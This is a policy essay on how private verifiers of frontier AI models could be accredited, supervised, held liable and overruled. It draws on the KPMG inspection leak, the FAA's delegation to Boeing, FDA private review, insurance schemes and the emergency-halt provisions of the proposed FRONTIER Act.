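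Some evidence suggests that the inspections improve audits. Several foreign governments used to stop the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited US-listed companies. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but the study suggests that inspecting auditors can help even when clients choose and pay them.

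Back-checks work much less well when the auditor knows which files the inspectors will pick. In 2014, the PCAOB found deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits it inspected. The next year, KPMG hired a PCAOB official, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Two of his former colleagues leaked more. One soon joined KPMG, and the other hoped to. In 2016, KPMG staff reviewed audits on the leaked list that they had already signed off on, and improved the files before the inspectors arrived.

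KPMG told regulators about the leak in 2017, after one of its partners reported it. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams. Limits on PCAOB staff moving to audit firms might have prevented much of the leaking, since the hope of a job at KPMG gave them a reason to do it. An AI accreditor would have far fewer examinations to choose from than the PCAOB, so verifiers could often guess which ones it would repeat. It could avoid this by picking them at random after the verifiers had filed their reports.

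The sharp fall in audit deficiencies in 2025 is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that random variation had a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing it. It suggests that audits improved, inspection methods changed, or the regulator became more lenient.

There are reasons to suspect leniency. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left under pressure in July 2025. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases that year, down from 51 in 2024, and its penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports that 84% of the 2025 cases came before Williams left. But enforcement is separate from inspection, and deficiencies had already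 begun to fall in 2024, while she was in charge.

Foreign results don't settle the question. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34% of the files it inspected in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Most of Canada's improvement therefore came in 2024, a year before the biggest American fall. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a worldwide rise in inspection findings in a 2025 survey. These comparisons are rough because regulators select files and count problems differently. An AI accreditor could make its results easier to interpret by inspecting a small random sample under the same rules every year.

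The PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. It gets most of its money from a levy on public companies and brokers, so it doesn't need a yearly grant from Congress. But the SEC announced in January that it had cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). The House voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB, though the Senate dropped the idea. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is reconsidering the inspection programme and parts of a delayed standard on firms' quality controls, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). ARI's fund would be just as exposed if political appointees set its budget.

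### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, a unit tests aircraft, approves designs and judges whether they meet the rules. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) explains that the unit's members legally represent the FAA, although Boeing employs and pays them. An AI verifier would be a separate company from the developer, but its accreditor could still lose track of what it had delegated, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

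The 737 MAX had 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft was safe. The FAA at first delegated 28 of them to Boeing's unit. By November 2016 it had delegated 79, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but a single faulty sensor could still activate it. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. MCAS contributed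 to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so delegation wasn't the only problem. But the FAA would have been harder to deceive if more of its own engineers had worked on the system. A House committee investigation also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of respondents from Boeing's unit said they had perceived undue pressure.

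The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the individual members of such units and penalizes manufacturers that interfere with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command, and the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a new critical feature. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against members through pay and furloughs.

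The FAA had also taken over the final check of each finished 737 MAX in 2019, and of each 787 in 2022. It tried to hand this work back to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found no objective criteria behind the decision, and the 787 decision was based on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

In the next, more careful attempt, which began in September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and since 20 July Boeing has again issued all the certificates. An AI accreditor could use a similar trial before handing work to a verifier. The FAA's trial was imperfect because Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and comparable results on finished aircraft don't show that Boeing can safely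 judge a new design.

Delegation is hard to avoid in aviation, where View from the Wing counts roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Closer supervision also takes time. The FAA approved the 737 MAX 10 in October after years of delays (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). But the FAA could have kept control of a system as dangerous as MCAS without taking back all the routine work. Similarly, an AI accreditor could insist on seeing any major change to a model's safeguards, even if a verifier does most of the checking.

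### Should victims be able to sue a verifier?

The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The protection would cover any catastrophe involving a model that the verifier assessed while licensed. Victims would have to meet a higher standard of proof than in most civil cases, and they couldn't demand the verifier's documents until it had a chance to ask a judge to dismiss the case. If a cyberattack cost businesses $2 billion but injured nobody, the businesses couldn't sue the verifier, even if it had deliberately falsified its report.

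The best argument for immunity is that a catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier. A firm that earned $450,000 for an examination couldn't pay for billions of dollars in damage and might not find anyone to insure it. Careful firms might stay out of the market, leaving the work to firms with little to lose. Firms that did enter might fill their reports with vague warnings to protect themselves in court.

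ARI would give verifiers some protection from liability while the government examines the same risks, because the public isn't relying only on the verifier. That protection would shrink as verifiers took over the work, and they would have none when others relied on their examinations. Victims and their lawyers have a strong reason to look for negligence that a busy or friendly accreditor has missed, and courts can make verifiers hand over documents that the public would not otherwise see.

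But the threat of a lawsuit is limited by what the verifier can pay. If Tern has $30 million in assets besides its licence, liability raises its maximum loss from $100 million to $130 million, whether the catastrophe costs $1 billion or $10 billion. A lawsuit also comes only after harm, so it would rarely expose a lenient report that did no damage.

Congress could cap damages instead of ruling them out. German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million per audit for ordinary negligence, but sets no cap for gross negligence. A similar rule for AI verifiers, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would give victims some compensation and let insurers price their potential losses.

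### Replacing verifiers with insurers

The AI Frontiers essay against developer-hired verifiers, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Developers would presumably still choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that ignored a danger would risk its own money.

Suppose Northgate must carry $10 billion of insurance. If it is careful, it has a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that uses up the full amount, so the insurer expects to pay $50 million a year. If it is careless, the chance is 2% and the expected payout is $200 million a year. An insurer that charged a careless Northgate only $50 million would lose $150 million a year on average, so the insurer has good reason to inspect Northgate's practices and demand changes. The Institute for Law and AI cites car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices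 that monitor how customers drive.

Because catastrophes are rare, even a careless Northgate would probably go years without a claim, which weakens this incentive. A manager at its insurer who undercharged it might collect several bonuses and retire before anyone found out.

Pricing the risk is also difficult. If five developers went five years without a catastrophe, the insurer would have 25 developer-years of experience. That record would be compatible with almost no risk, but there would also be about a 5% chance of seeing it if each developer had an 11% chance of a catastrophe every year. The fair yearly price for $10 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than $1 billion.

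Insurers cover some rare disasters, such as hurricanes, which they can price partly because they have long records of past storms. They have far fewer nuclear accidents to learn from, and American law limits their exposure. Owners of large reactors buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, they all contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar scheme for AI, in which developers would share liability for one another's catastrophes and might insure themselves jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals, but five companies that all wanted to move faster could also agree to be lenient with one another.

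Developers could also raise the money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, where investors put up money in advance and receive a regular fee from the developer, but lose the money if a defined disaster happens. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, but investors would have to judge the same uncertain risk.

Trout (2024) would have the government cover disasters that private insurers can't, and charge developers according to their risk. The government could then raise Northgate's fee until Northgate improved its safeguards. But the government would need its own examiners to set the fee. Trout also acknowledges that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's survival.

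Insurers are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If Congress made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, developers might be unable to operate legally.

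Insurers would need expert advice on how dangerous each model was, so they would probably hire verifiers themselves. Tern would then work for a company that loses money if Tern's report is too lenient. That would be better than working for Northgate, but Tern would have less reason to look for harms that the insurance didn't cover. If the law didn't hold Northgate responsible when a customer used its model to make a weapon, for example, the insurer would have little reason to pay Tern to test for that danger.

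## Should the final decision stay with the state?

Even a well-chosen and well-supervised verifier needs someone to act on its report. Northgate's case involves four separate acts. First, someone finds the facts, for example that a manager cancelled the second biology test. Second, someone gives an opinion on adequacy, for example that a threshold of 20 solved problems is too high. Third, someone decides that Northgate broke a legal duty. Fourth, someone fines Northgate or orders it to stop using the model.

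Northgate can ignore a finding or an opinion if it is willing to accept the bad publicity, but it can't ignore a fine or a halt. The table shows who would take each of these actions under ARI's blueprint and the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Act | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Government examiners, later joined by accredited verifiers on compliance | The licensed verifier, and the yearly auditor on compliance |
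| Giving an opinion on adequacy | The government only | The licensed verifier |
| Deciding that the developer broke a duty | The government | A court, if the US Attorney General or a state attorney general sues |
| Ordering a penalty | The government | A court |
| Ordering a halt | A senior official, with a court's approval if the halt is to last | The Secretary of Commerce |

Both plans therefore leave coercion to the state. They differ in how they treat the opinion on adequacy. If Tern considers Northgate's threshold too high, the bill provides for no binding decision about it until the danger is serious enough for an emergency order, unless the Under Secretary's regulations provide for one earlier.

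The Under Secretary does have to judge adequacy when she disciplines a verifier, because she must revoke its licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk. She could therefore find Northgate's model too dangerous and revoke Tern's licence, but her finding would not require Northgate to do anything.

Developers disagree about whether the state should be able to block their releases. Khan contrasts OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, whose government evaluator couldn't block a release, with the framework Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. OpenAI would rely on disclosure and on liability for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

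### How much risk should the public bear?

The main argument for having the state decide what is adequate is that this decision determines how much danger people must live with. Suppose Tern applies the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against risks, to a model that should bring $20 billion in benefits, and estimates a 1% chance that the model will cause a $1 trillion catastrophe.

*expected loss: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion*

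The model passes. If another verifier estimates the chance at 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Better evidence might resolve that technical disagreement. But even if everyone agreed on 1%, many people would refuse to accept that chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, especially if most of the benefits went to somebody else. Tern's biologists have no special authority to overrule them.

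This is a strong argument for having the state set the standard, but a weaker one for having the state apply it. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that nearby residents' risk of prompt death from a reactor accident shouldn't exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Choosing that number was a political judgement, but estimating whether a particular reactor meets it is mostly engineering, which a private firm could do.

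Part of the work of examining adequacy looks delegable under ARI's own definition, although ARI says the government should never delegate it. ARI defines an adequacy examination as a check of whether a developer's framework meets the federal minimum standards in force. If those standards capped the biology threshold at 10 problems, Tern could see that Northgate's 20 was too high without making a political judgement. ARI wants to keep this work in government because the findings help shape the next standards. But verifiers could supply findings without writing standards, and ARI already wants them to contribute information to the next cycle.

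The argument against delegation is much stronger when the standard is vague, as it probably will be for several years. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their methods. But the standard "benefits outweigh risks" is so vague that a verifier's benchmarks would partly determine how much risk the public bears.

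The Under Secretary would approve those benchmarks when she licensed the verifier. The bill requires public comment on her regulations, but not on an individual verifier's plan. Khan makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would help CAISI develop its measurements. She argues that a neutral law that relies on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. Publishing each verifier's benchmarks for comment before licensing the verifier would help, provided the verifier could keep the test questions secret.

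### Appeals, secrets and lenient deciders

Anyone with the power to shut down a company's main product should have to give reasons and face an appeal. Federal agencies generally must do both. Congress could require the same of a private verifier, for example by letting Northgate appeal Tern's ruling to an agency and then to a court. The need for appeals therefore doesn't rule out letting a private verifier decide first, as long as the appeal comes before the ruling harms the company.

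When the state makes the decision, people also have less protection against inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. If the government ignored Tern's warnings about Northgate, people who might die in an epidemic would have little chance of forcing it to act.

The FRONTIER Act partly remedies this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive verifiers' reports and sue developers for penalties themselves. A friendly administration in Washington therefore couldn't protect Northgate just by doing nothing. But once the US Attorney General sues over a violation, the states must wait. They can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding resolution on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might shut them out.

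The state also has information that verifiers don't. Suppose intelligence agencies learn that a terrorist group is trying to make a pathogen that Northgate's model gives good advice about. The government might reasonably demand stronger safeguards even though Tern had found the existing ones adequate. Khan accepts that classified intelligence is a real advantage, but thinks sharing it may be harder than gathering it. She says the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use it in AI evaluations don't yet exist in usable form.

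Classified evidence also makes a decision harder to contest. When a developer has a hearing on a provisional halt, the FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary give it "all information on which the Secretary relied". The provision has no exception for classified material, although the bill allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex in reports to Congress. The Secretary might have to choose between revealing a secret and leaving out the best evidence. Many disputes, such as whether Northgate ran a test, can be decided without classified information.

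Finally, if private verifiers made the final decision, a developer could shop around for one. Suppose there are three verifiers, each with a 30% chance of accepting Northgate's threshold, and Northgate can ask for their views before hiring one.

*chance that at least one accepts: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%*

If their decisions were binding, Northgate would be about twice as likely to win approval as it would be with a randomly chosen verifier. Assigning verifiers would solve this problem without moving the decision to the state. Companies can shop for public regulators too. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched regulators by changing its bank's charter, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also supervised Washington Mutual. Neither ARI nor the FRONTIER Act would let AI developers choose their regulator, so a public decision would prevent shopping here.

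### What American law lets private bodies decide

The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected especially to giving this power to companies whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they would regulate.

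Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission, which made the final decision.

More recent cases have tested how much control the government must keep. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the law was unconstitutional because the FTC couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power.

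In 2024 the same court accepted the amended rule-making system but rejected the authority's enforcement powers. The authority could investigate people, impose penalties and go to court, while the FTC could review penalties only afterwards. Other appeals courts upheld the law, partly because the FTC could write rules to control enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated decisions on both sides and told the appeals courts to reconsider the cases. This left it unclear whether a private body could lawfully enforce such rules, and anyone drafting an AI bill would need to check how those courts have ruled since.

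The Supreme Court wanted the lower courts to take account of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided days earlier. In that case, a private non-profit estimated how much telephone companies should pay into a fund for affordable service. The Federal Communications Commission could revise the estimates, but if it did nothing for 14 days, the resulting charge took effect. The Court upheld the system because the non-profit advised the commission and remained subordinate to it.

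The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, wanted to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. In November 2024 an appeals court let FINRA's hearing go ahead but temporarily barred it from expelling the firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, had a chance to review the expulsion, because the firm could otherwise be out of business before that review. The ruling was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

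Under these precedents, the FRONTIER Act's use of verifiers is probably permissible, because their opinions don't bind developers. The legal risk would grow if the Under Secretary's rules required Northgate to make any corrections Tern prescribed. It would be greater still for Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which could fine their clients. They could argue that clients agreed to the fines by contract, but the law would have forced every client to sign such a contract with one of these regulators.

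Federal contracting rules make a similar distinction. A 1998 law defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This includes decisions that significantly affect people's life, liberty or property, but not gathering information or advising officials. Under this definition, a contractor could find facts about Northgate and recommend a fine, but not impose one. These rules limit what agencies can contract out, so they wouldn't directly stop Congress from giving more power to licensed firms that developers hire.

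Guidance from 2011 warns agencies that a contractor's advice can become so extensive, or so close to the finished decision, that officials are no longer really the ones deciding.

### Private review of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used private reviewers since 1996 while keeping the final decision for itself. It began with a pilot scheme, which Congress wrote into law the next year. To sell a moderate-risk medical device in the US, the manufacturer usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For many of these devices, the manufacturer can hire an accredited private reviewer instead of applying directly to the FDA. The reviewer examines the evidence and sends the FDA a recommendation, and the FDA has 30 days to decide. The riskiest class of devices isn't eligible.

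The EU's notified bodies, by contrast, issue certificates themselves. National authorities can step in later, but they don't normally approve each device first.

The FDA's system prevents a manufacturer from buying a final approval, but it has often made the government repeat the private reviewers' work. In a 2017 agreement with the device industry, when the programme was more than 20 years old, the FDA promised to work towards eliminating "routine re-review". Repeating a review was also expensive for the FDA, because manufacturers that use a private reviewer don't pay the FDA's ordinary application fee, which was about $24,000 in fiscal year 2025.

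How much work an AI regulator would save depends on the quality of the reports it receives. Suppose a full government examination takes 24 person-weeks, as in the earlier staffing estimate, while reading a verifier's report and checking its main evidence takes four. Suppose also that the government repeats the whole examination whenever the report is poor.

| Share of poor reports | Average government work per examination |
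|---|---|
| 0% | 4 person-weeks |
| 30% | 11.2 person-weeks |
| 80% | 23.2 person-weeks |

If more than about 83% of reports were poor, private review would increase the government's workload. Even at 30%, it would save only about half of the government's time, and somebody would still have to pay the verifiers.

Under the 2017 agreement, the FDA also promised to train and audit reviewers, and to publish performance figures for each reviewer with at least five completed applications. These were to include how often it put a reviewer's applications on hold and how long the applications took to clear. An AI verifier that reported on each of its two clients every six months would complete only four reports a year. The FDA's figures also measure how well reviewers prepare applications, not whether the devices later injure patients.

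The FDA has another advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because its private reviewers compare a new device with a known one, often using established technical standards. There is no equally settled way to compare a new AI model with a safe predecessor. Officials would therefore have more reason to repeat an AI verifier's work, and if they reached a different answer, they would find it harder to tell whether the verifier was wrong.

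### When the state decides badly

Busy officials may stop repeating the verifier's checks and might then sign whatever the verifier sends, as FAA engineers came close to doing when they lost track of what they had delegated to Boeing. The public would then have one safeguard while believing it had two. The approval rate alone can't reveal this, because an official who approves every recommendation may have excellent verifiers or may never read their reports. Officials could record their own view of a random sample of cases before they see the verifier's, then publish how often the two differed.

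The opposite danger is that officials decide for themselves but decide badly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before deciding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but doesn't need her agreement. The Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods that bear on the danger. A Secretary who never published any methods could therefore issue a final order without a technical assessment.

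Political pressure is harder to remove, but the bill would limit improvised orders like the directive against Fable 5. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other restriction based on that ground. Officials might get around this by giving a different reason, such as an ordinary trade or security concern, and courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

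None of this makes the state fast. But private verifiers could do the slow work beforehand, so that an official deciding about Northgate already had the logs, the interviews and a list of possible corrections. The state would still make the final decision, but it could do so sooner.

Even proposals that rely heavily on the state use some private testers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the Democrat's framework, which would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. Certified non-profits could join government officials in testing systems already in use. Companies would also have to maintain shutdown systems that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. An inspector could act much faster than a cabinet secretary, but one person's mistake could shut down a service that millions of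 people use. Jayapal hasn't yet turned the framework into a bill.

### Emergency orders

Any system of appeals is hardest to run in an emergency, because a late halt may be useless and a mistaken one very expensive. ARI and the FRONTIER Act would both let the government act before a court rules, but they differ in how soon a judge becomes involved.

| | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
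| Who orders the halt | A senior official in an office named by law | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Warning to the developer | Order takes effect immediately | Notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent |
| First time limit | 72 hours, unless the government petitions a court | At most 45 days |
| Court review of the first order | A court must approve any extension | Generally none, except for some constitutional claims |
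| Test in court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Whether a final order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful |
| Longer orders | Subject to the court's ruling and appeals | 90 days, renewable any number of times on a new finding |

ARI's 72-hour limit gives the government little time to prepare a court petition, perhaps while it is still working out what the model can do. But the government only has to file within that time, and the order then stays in force while the court considers the case.

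This protects developers from a halt that officials can't justify to a judge. But the order also lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI leaves open, so a dangerous model could return to use because a judge was slow. Gottheimer's bill carries a similar risk if the NSA is slow. Congress could give the court a deadline but keep the order in force until the court rules.

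Under the FRONTIER Act, Northgate would have ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and the provisional order would expire no later than seven days after that. If Northgate asked for a hearing the day after receiving the order, the order could remain in force for up to 38 days. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but could choose the officer who runs the hearing.

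To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. Northgate could then challenge both orders in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but under the bill the final order would stay in effect until a judge stopped it or it expired. Under ARI's plan, a halt ends unless a judge agrees to it. This difference probably matters more than the one between the legal tests.

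The bill's approach gives the government time to investigate and keeps a developer from releasing a model before a court understands the danger. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. Northgate couldn't get around the order by making a modified copy, because the order would normally cover modified versions and later models trained substantially on the halted model's outputs.

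The drawback is that the Secretary's power would go largely unchecked for a long period. If Northgate earned $10 billion a year from the model, a 45-day halt would cost it about $1.2 billion in sales, and a rival might take its customers. If the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court could review the order only if Northgate had a constitutional claim that the bill allows. That exception covers claims that the emergency powers themselves are unconstitutional, so it might not cover a claim that the Secretary used them just to punish a political opponent.

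The government might not tell the public about the halt, since the Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would have to receive a copy of a provisional order within three days, and the Secretary couldn't issue another against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed. These limits would make a long series of secret halts difficult, but a single badly timed one could still ruin a launch.

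The bill protects less against a Secretary who does too little. If Tern warned of an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would have no deadline for answering and wouldn't have to give written reasons for refusing to act. Requiring a prompt written answer, with a copy to Congress, would make it harder for the Secretary to ignore or hide the warning.

A quick halt can be worth its cost even when the danger is unlikely. With the invented figures above, giving up $1.2 billion in sales would be worthwhile if it removed more than a 0.12% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Some releases also can't be reversed. If Northgate published the model for anyone to download, a later order couldn't retrieve every copy. This is a good reason to let the government act first, but not to delay court review for weeks, because a court can review an order while it remains in force.

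Aviation law already has a faster procedure. If the FAA revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate and declares an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board has five days to answer and 60 days to decide the whole case, and the revocation normally stays in force during the five-day review. AI emergencies may be harder to judge, but a similar review would give Northgate an outside answer long before the FRONTIER Act's 45 days were up. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text of Trahan's redraft was still unreleased, so Congress has time to add such a review.
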